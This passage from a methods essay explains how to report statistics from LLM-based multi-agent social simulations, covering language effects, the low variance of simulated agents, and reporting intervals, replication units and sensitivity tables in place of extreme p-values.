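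The language of an experiment can matter as much as its format. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, simulated groups of ten agents and increased the share instructed to behave ethically. An index of harmful group behaviour fell sharply in English (Hedges' g = −1.84, p < 0.0001) but rose in Japanese (g = 0.77, p = 0.038). A later study found the English benefit in all three model families it tested, but the Japanese reversal depended on the model. The very small p-value in English did not show that the effect would hold in Japanese.

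Simulated people also tend to vary less than real ones. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies. Most compared simulated behaviour with real data, but fewer than half assessed its variance, and most of those that did found less variance than in human populations. In one number-guessing experiment, GPT-4 favoured the same numbers as people (33, 50 and 66) but chose other numbers much less often. Wu and colleagues call this acting as an "average persona".

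Low variance inflates d even if the simulation gets the average right. Suppose a message lowers hostility by 0.6 points on a ten-point scale among both simulated and real people. If the standard deviation is 0.3 among the simulated people and 1.5 among the real ones, d is 2.0 in the simulation and 0.4 among real people. A researcher who used the simulated d to plan a human study with 80% power would recruit about four people per group but need about 98. Wu and colleagues recommend reporting the variance alongside the average, and limiting claims to broad collective patterns when the variance is too low.

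### What to report in place of an extreme p-value

The raw difference and its interval should come first, as in any comparison. In the governance simulation, average autonomy was 0.097 higher with governance, with a t-interval of about 0.075 to 0.119 based on the implied standard deviations. Average cooperation was 9.9 points lower, with an interval of about 8 to 12 points. Readers can see the trade-off between autonomy and cooperation from these figures, but not from a d of 10.7. If a journal requires a p-value, "p < 0.001" is enough for any value below that.

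The report should also name the unit of replication and give the number of units next to the interval. In the governance simulation the unit is the run, so the sample size is five per condition, not the 80 agents or 100 time steps. Hansen and colleagues also used five seeds and gave means and standard deviations across runs for most quantities, but they pooled action frequencies over all decisions. An agent that stays active makes 150 decisions over five runs of 30 rounds, and these aren't independent because each agent remembers its previous ten rounds. An interval for an action frequency should come from the five run-level percentages.

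The most useful addition is a table showing the same difference under other settings. For the governance simulation, it would include runs with the dose and decay adjustments switched off, with several values in place of the constant 0.18, with differently worded prompts and with a second language model. Each row needs results for both conditions, because results for the governed system alone can't show how the difference changes. If the difference is 0.10 in one row and 0.01 in another, readers learn more from that range than from a smaller p-value for either row.
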